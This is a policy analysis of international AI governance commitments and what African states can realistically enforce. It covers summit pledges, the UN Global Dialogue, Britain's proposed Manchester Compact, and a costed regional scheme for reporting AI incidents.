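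The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance creates no duties or deadlines for states. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets it up as a place to discuss civilian AI for up to two days a year. A panel of 40 scientists reports to it, and two co-chairs write a summary. The first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, gaps in computing power and skills, human rights and child protection, and the need for cooperation.

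Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" comes closest to a set of safety rules. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
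- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Britain would therefore be asking other governments for promises that it has not yet written into a dedicated law of its own. The government has not announced who would check compliance with such an agreement or what would happen after a breach.

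| Commitment | African participants | Check on what states do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | None |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | None |
| Paris, 2025 | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, AU Commission | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, The Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | None |
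| Network of institutes | Kenya | Members see one another's test results |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all | None; the co-chairs summarise the discussion |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | South Africa and the AU, as G20 members | Not announced |

Only Kenya and Rwanda joined all four summit texts. Nigeria joined the first three but is not on the New Delhi list.

### Have governments kept their AI pledges?

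No published study seems to score African governments on the summit texts. The G7 and G20 research groups at the University of Toronto score governments on a selection of summit promises, sometimes including promises on AI, but South Africa is the only African country in the G7 or G20. A government gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The scores measure compliance, not effect.

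In 2025, a team that included Stanford University researchers graded 16 AI companies on their voluntary promises to the White House. On average, the companies earned a little over half the available points overall, but less than a fifth of the points for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The team graded what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without saying so would also have scored badly.

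Judging roughly by the summit texts, governments as a group kept their promises to meet, study and cooperate. They have much less to show for their promise of proposals on severe-risk thresholds, which might have led to limits on developers. At Bletchley they said they would meet again in 2024, and they did. In Seoul they looked forward to a final scientific report on AI risks before the Paris summit, and it came out in January 2025. They also supported a network of institutes, which now exists. But the threshold proposals are missing from the Paris statement.

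### What these states can and cannot affect

An African government has most influence over the AI that its own ministries, police, hospitals and banks use. It can refuse to buy a system, switch one off or require a bank to explain one, wherever the developer is. But sometimes the government itself misuses AI. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) describes networks of accounts that promoted the Kenyan government's side during the 2024 protests against a tax bill. Some used AI-generated pictures of protesters with Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling. The paper treats this as abuse of AI by the state and gives Ethiopian propaganda as another example.

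Governments can also collect evidence of failures that developers abroad might never see. The Costa Rican co-chair of the UN session said that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital data. For example, testers in San Francisco may not notice that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa.

Hosting matters less at present, since Tombe and Kilungu put Africa's share of the world's data centres at 2 percent. That could change, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, warned the session that developers may move to places with weaker oversight. A government would find it easier to set conditions before a company builds a large site than after the site employs people and pays taxes.

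Governments can only partly control misuse. A fraudster in Accra can use a foreign model over the internet or download one, but the police can still investigate the fraud. A health ministry can restrict access to dangerous pathogens, which makes an AI system's advice less useful to an attacker. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the Seoul ministers cited, already requires every state to keep such materials from non-state groups.

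African states also have 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. Those votes could soon matter, because the Assembly can reconsider the mandates of the Dialogue and the scientific panel at a review in the session that begins in September 2027.

Even full compliance by all 55 AU members would not make frontier models safe, because a company in California or Hangzhou could still train a dangerous one. According to the Costa Rican co-chair, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those everywhere else 13, which gives the two countries 88 percent of the total. They also held about 90 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

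Burnham mainly fears AI that improves itself with little human direction. This would happen inside a developer's own data centres, possibly before any release. Britain's AI Security Institute has said there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An African regulator can't fix these problems, but it can limit the harm at home and supply evidence about what goes wrong.

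### Duties in order of the capacity they need

| Duty | Minimum capacity | Would an unenforced promise hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Not using AI to fake evidence against critics | None | Probably not in a crisis |
| Naming a contact point | One official | Yes, though the official may not answer |
| Publishing a register of AI in public bodies | A few clerks and cooperative ministries | Partly |
| Reporting serious incidents | A small team that can demand information | Only if members get something back |
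| Assessing AI before public bodies buy it | Several specialists, whom states can share | Partly |
| Checking who rents large amounts of computing power | Inspectors with technical and financial skills | Only if suppliers insist |
| Testing frontier models | Many specialists, computing power and developers' cooperation | Not by one state alone |

A government's ability to keep a promise is a poor guide to whether it will. A government needs no staff to refrain from spreading faked pictures, but it would probably break a promise to refrain when it mattered, just as Uganda and Tanzania shut down the internet during elections despite the African Commission's rules against doing so.

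Naming a contact point takes few resources, and members of the African Peer Review Mechanism already appoint officials to represent them. But several members closed their review offices after the first review. An outside body could test the contact points by sending each one a message every few months and publishing how long it took to reply.

A register of public AI systems depends on ministries disclosing what they use. Nigeria's large shortfall in data-protection filings is a discouraging precedent. Health and education ministries might still comply, particularly if the treasury refused to pay for unregistered systems. Security services would probably claim an exemption.

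Governments could neglect AI incident reports as they neglected the Democracy Charter's state reports, which brought them little in return. Police forces share information much more readily when it leads to arrests, as in INTERPOL's Operation Serengeti 2.0. Governments are more likely to comply with a duty to report incidents if each report quickly brings them a useful warning or an expert's help.

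The joint reviews by southern African medicines regulators are a better precedent for states assessing AI systems together before buying them. The same approach would suit an AI system that reads chest X-rays. It would work less well for face-recognition cameras, since an interior ministry may want the cameras whatever the assessors find.

Checks on data centre customers would resemble banks' checks against money laundering. Mozambique and Burkina Faso strengthened their financial supervisors while they were on an international grey list. A government that wants investment in data centres has little reason to check the investors' customers unless chip makers, cloud companies or the governments that license chip exports require it. A commitment to make these checks could hold under that pressure, but outsiders would then be enforcing it.

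Almost no African state can test frontier models on its own. Pakistan's delegate told the UN session that a nation "cannot trust what it cannot assess", and that developing countries would have to accept assurances they had no means to verify. That is a better argument for joining shared tests, as Kenya has done, than for promising a national laboratory. Zimbabwe's experience suggests that a government can take much longer to open new AI institutions than to announce them.

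### A regional duty to report incidents

Suppose ten neighbouring states agree that companies and public bodies must report serious AI incidents within 72 hours. A serious incident could be a death, a wave of wrongful arrests, a large fraud or a cyberattack in which an AI system played a substantial part. National contact points pass the reports to a shared technical body, which warns the other members and investigates the worst cases.

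At the UN session, an adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said that several monitors track AI failures, but no law requires anyone to report to them, and a lesson from one country may not reach regulators elsewhere before the same failure happens again. The shared body would fill this gap. If a bank in Lusaka found that its telephone system accepted cloned voices, for example, the body could warn nine other central banks the same week.

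Victims and journalists should also be able to report incidents directly to the shared body, so that it can see those a government has hidden. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, told the session that incident systems often leave out the people who suffered the harm. She wants reports to identify them so that investigators can later find a remedy for them.

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board may be the closest existing model for staffing the shared body. It investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot make rules or fine anyone. In the 2010s, its roughly 400 employees handled about 2,500 cases a year, or about six per employee. The other figures below are assumptions.

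| Work | Calculation | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reading reports and sending warnings | 300 reports × 1 day ÷ 200 working days | 1.5 |
| Investigating the worst fifth | 60 cases ÷ 6 per employee | 10 |
| Scoring the members | 10 states × 30 days ÷ 200 working days | 1.5 |
| Helping weak contact points | Two teams of two | 4 |
| Management, law and translation | | 3 |
| National contact points | 10 states × 2 officials | 20 |
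| **Total** | | **40** |

At an average cost of $60,000 per person, salaries would come to $2.4 million a year. With another $600,000 for travel, computing and offices, each state's share would be $300,000. The money available for UNDP's ratification project would fund this scheme for about two years.

The estimate could easily be wrong. Accident investigators can examine wreckage, but a foreign company may hold an AI system's records and refuse to release them. If each investigation took twice as long, the total would rise to 50 people. If only 5 percent of incidents were reported, the body would receive 15 reports a year, and would need fewer investigators and more people to visit hospitals, banks and ministries.

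The body should publish scores for how well states report incidents, not for how many they have. Suppose State A learns of 40 incidents and reports 36 on time, for a score of 90 percent. State B reports none, but victims and journalists tell the body about eight incidents there, so it scores zero. If the body ranked states by their number of incidents, State B would look safer.

If a state scored below 50 percent for two half-years in a row, the body would also offer it two visiting specialists for six months, paid from the common budget. The offer should be automatic, because AU leaders rarely vote to single out one another's governments. If a government accepted and its score rose, the problem was probably a lack of capacity. If it refused, the body would publish the refusal and could stop sharing its product assessments. It should keep sending safety warnings, since withholding those would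 harm the public.

This scheme would probably work quite well for incidents at banks, hospitals and telecoms companies, where governments have little to hide. It would work less well for incidents involving the police and intelligence services. The contact point could sit inside a regulator that companies already obey, such as the central bank, to avoid creating another underfunded office. Funding would remain the weak point, since donors may leave and AU members often pay late. A small fee on each registered AI system, like the fees that fund many aviation regulators, would provide steadier income.

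### Where the comparison with AU treaties is weak

AI changes much faster than the AU makes treaties. A member of the UN's scientific panel said that AI's capabilities double every few months. A treaty that listed dangerous capabilities would be out of date before most parliaments had considered it. Negotiators can partly avoid this problem by putting only lasting duties in the treaty, such as reporting incidents and answering other states, and letting a technical body revise the details. ICAO revises its aviation audit questions in much the same way.

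Voluntary technical standards can also spread quickly. The head of an AI governance company told the UN session that the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to other software, went from announcement to global standard in about 18 months. But its designers left out proper rules on what an AI system is allowed to do, and had to add them later. Companies adopted the protocol because it saved them work. A standard that slowed their products down would probably take much longer to spread.

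AI breaches are also much harder to see than coups or internet shutdowns. The head of the World Meteorological Organization told the session that her members build trust by comparing forecasts with the weather that follows. Nobody can check a company's claim that its model is safe so simply. The scientific panel's member said that AI governance frameworks are rarely tested, and then usually by the companies that built the systems. It therefore makes sense for states with few inspectors to choose duties that outsiders can observe, such as replying to test messages. These checks will still miss some serious dangers, including what a developer does with an unreleased model.

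The complaint about consent has some merit. The Costa Rican co-chair said that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main discussions of AI governance. Pakistan's delegate objected that a few states and companies set the standards for everyone else. Taking part was difficult even at the Geneva meeting, where a speaker from an Indian research centre stood in for a colleague who could not get a visa in time, and neither Togo nor Botswana spoke when the chairs called on them.

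Eight of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel are African, roughly matching Africa's share of the world's population. But as Spiniello points out, a few countries can still control the infrastructure and the agenda even when participation is broad.

However, a government's consent to a rule does not explain much about whether it complies. African governments followed money-laundering standards that rich countries largely wrote, and neglected data-protection rules that the AU itself adopted. The better reason to involve African governments is that outsiders may choose the wrong duties. Frontier developers at a summit might not think to require that models be tested in African languages, or that governments be stopped from using a safety law against their critics.

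The most serious difference is rivalry, which hardly matters in data protection. If the United States slowed its AI companies and China did not, China could gain a military and commercial lead, so each side has a strong reason to cheat and to suspect the other. Predictions about frontier AI based on the African record may therefore be too optimistic, because many AU promises failed even without a rival to fear. Britain's compact already faces this problem. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

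This is a reason to concentrate enforcement on the few states that host frontier developers. The results from Hoffman's team support penalties, and so does Downs's argument, because a limit on frontier training would constrain those states heavily. Agreement among two or three governments would also cover most of the risk from frontier AI, whereas it would not for data protection.

Such an agreement would still be hard to enforce. No court or regional body could punish the United States or China. They would have to deter each other, perhaps with limits on chips, investment or market access, and large customers such as the EU could add pressure. Deterrence worked for the American–Soviet arms treaties partly because each side could see much of what the other was doing. Satellites can spot a huge data centre, but they can't show what its computers are training. Checking that would require inspectors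 or monitoring equipment, which neither government has accepted.

African governments can't supply that enforcement, but they could ask for incident reports in return for their support. The Manchester Compact's guardrails already include prompt reports from developers. The AU, which has a seat in the G20, could propose that developers also send them to every country where the system is in use. Nigeria would then hear about a dangerous fault in a foreign model even if it had no laboratory, and its regulators would have a much better reason to send reports back.
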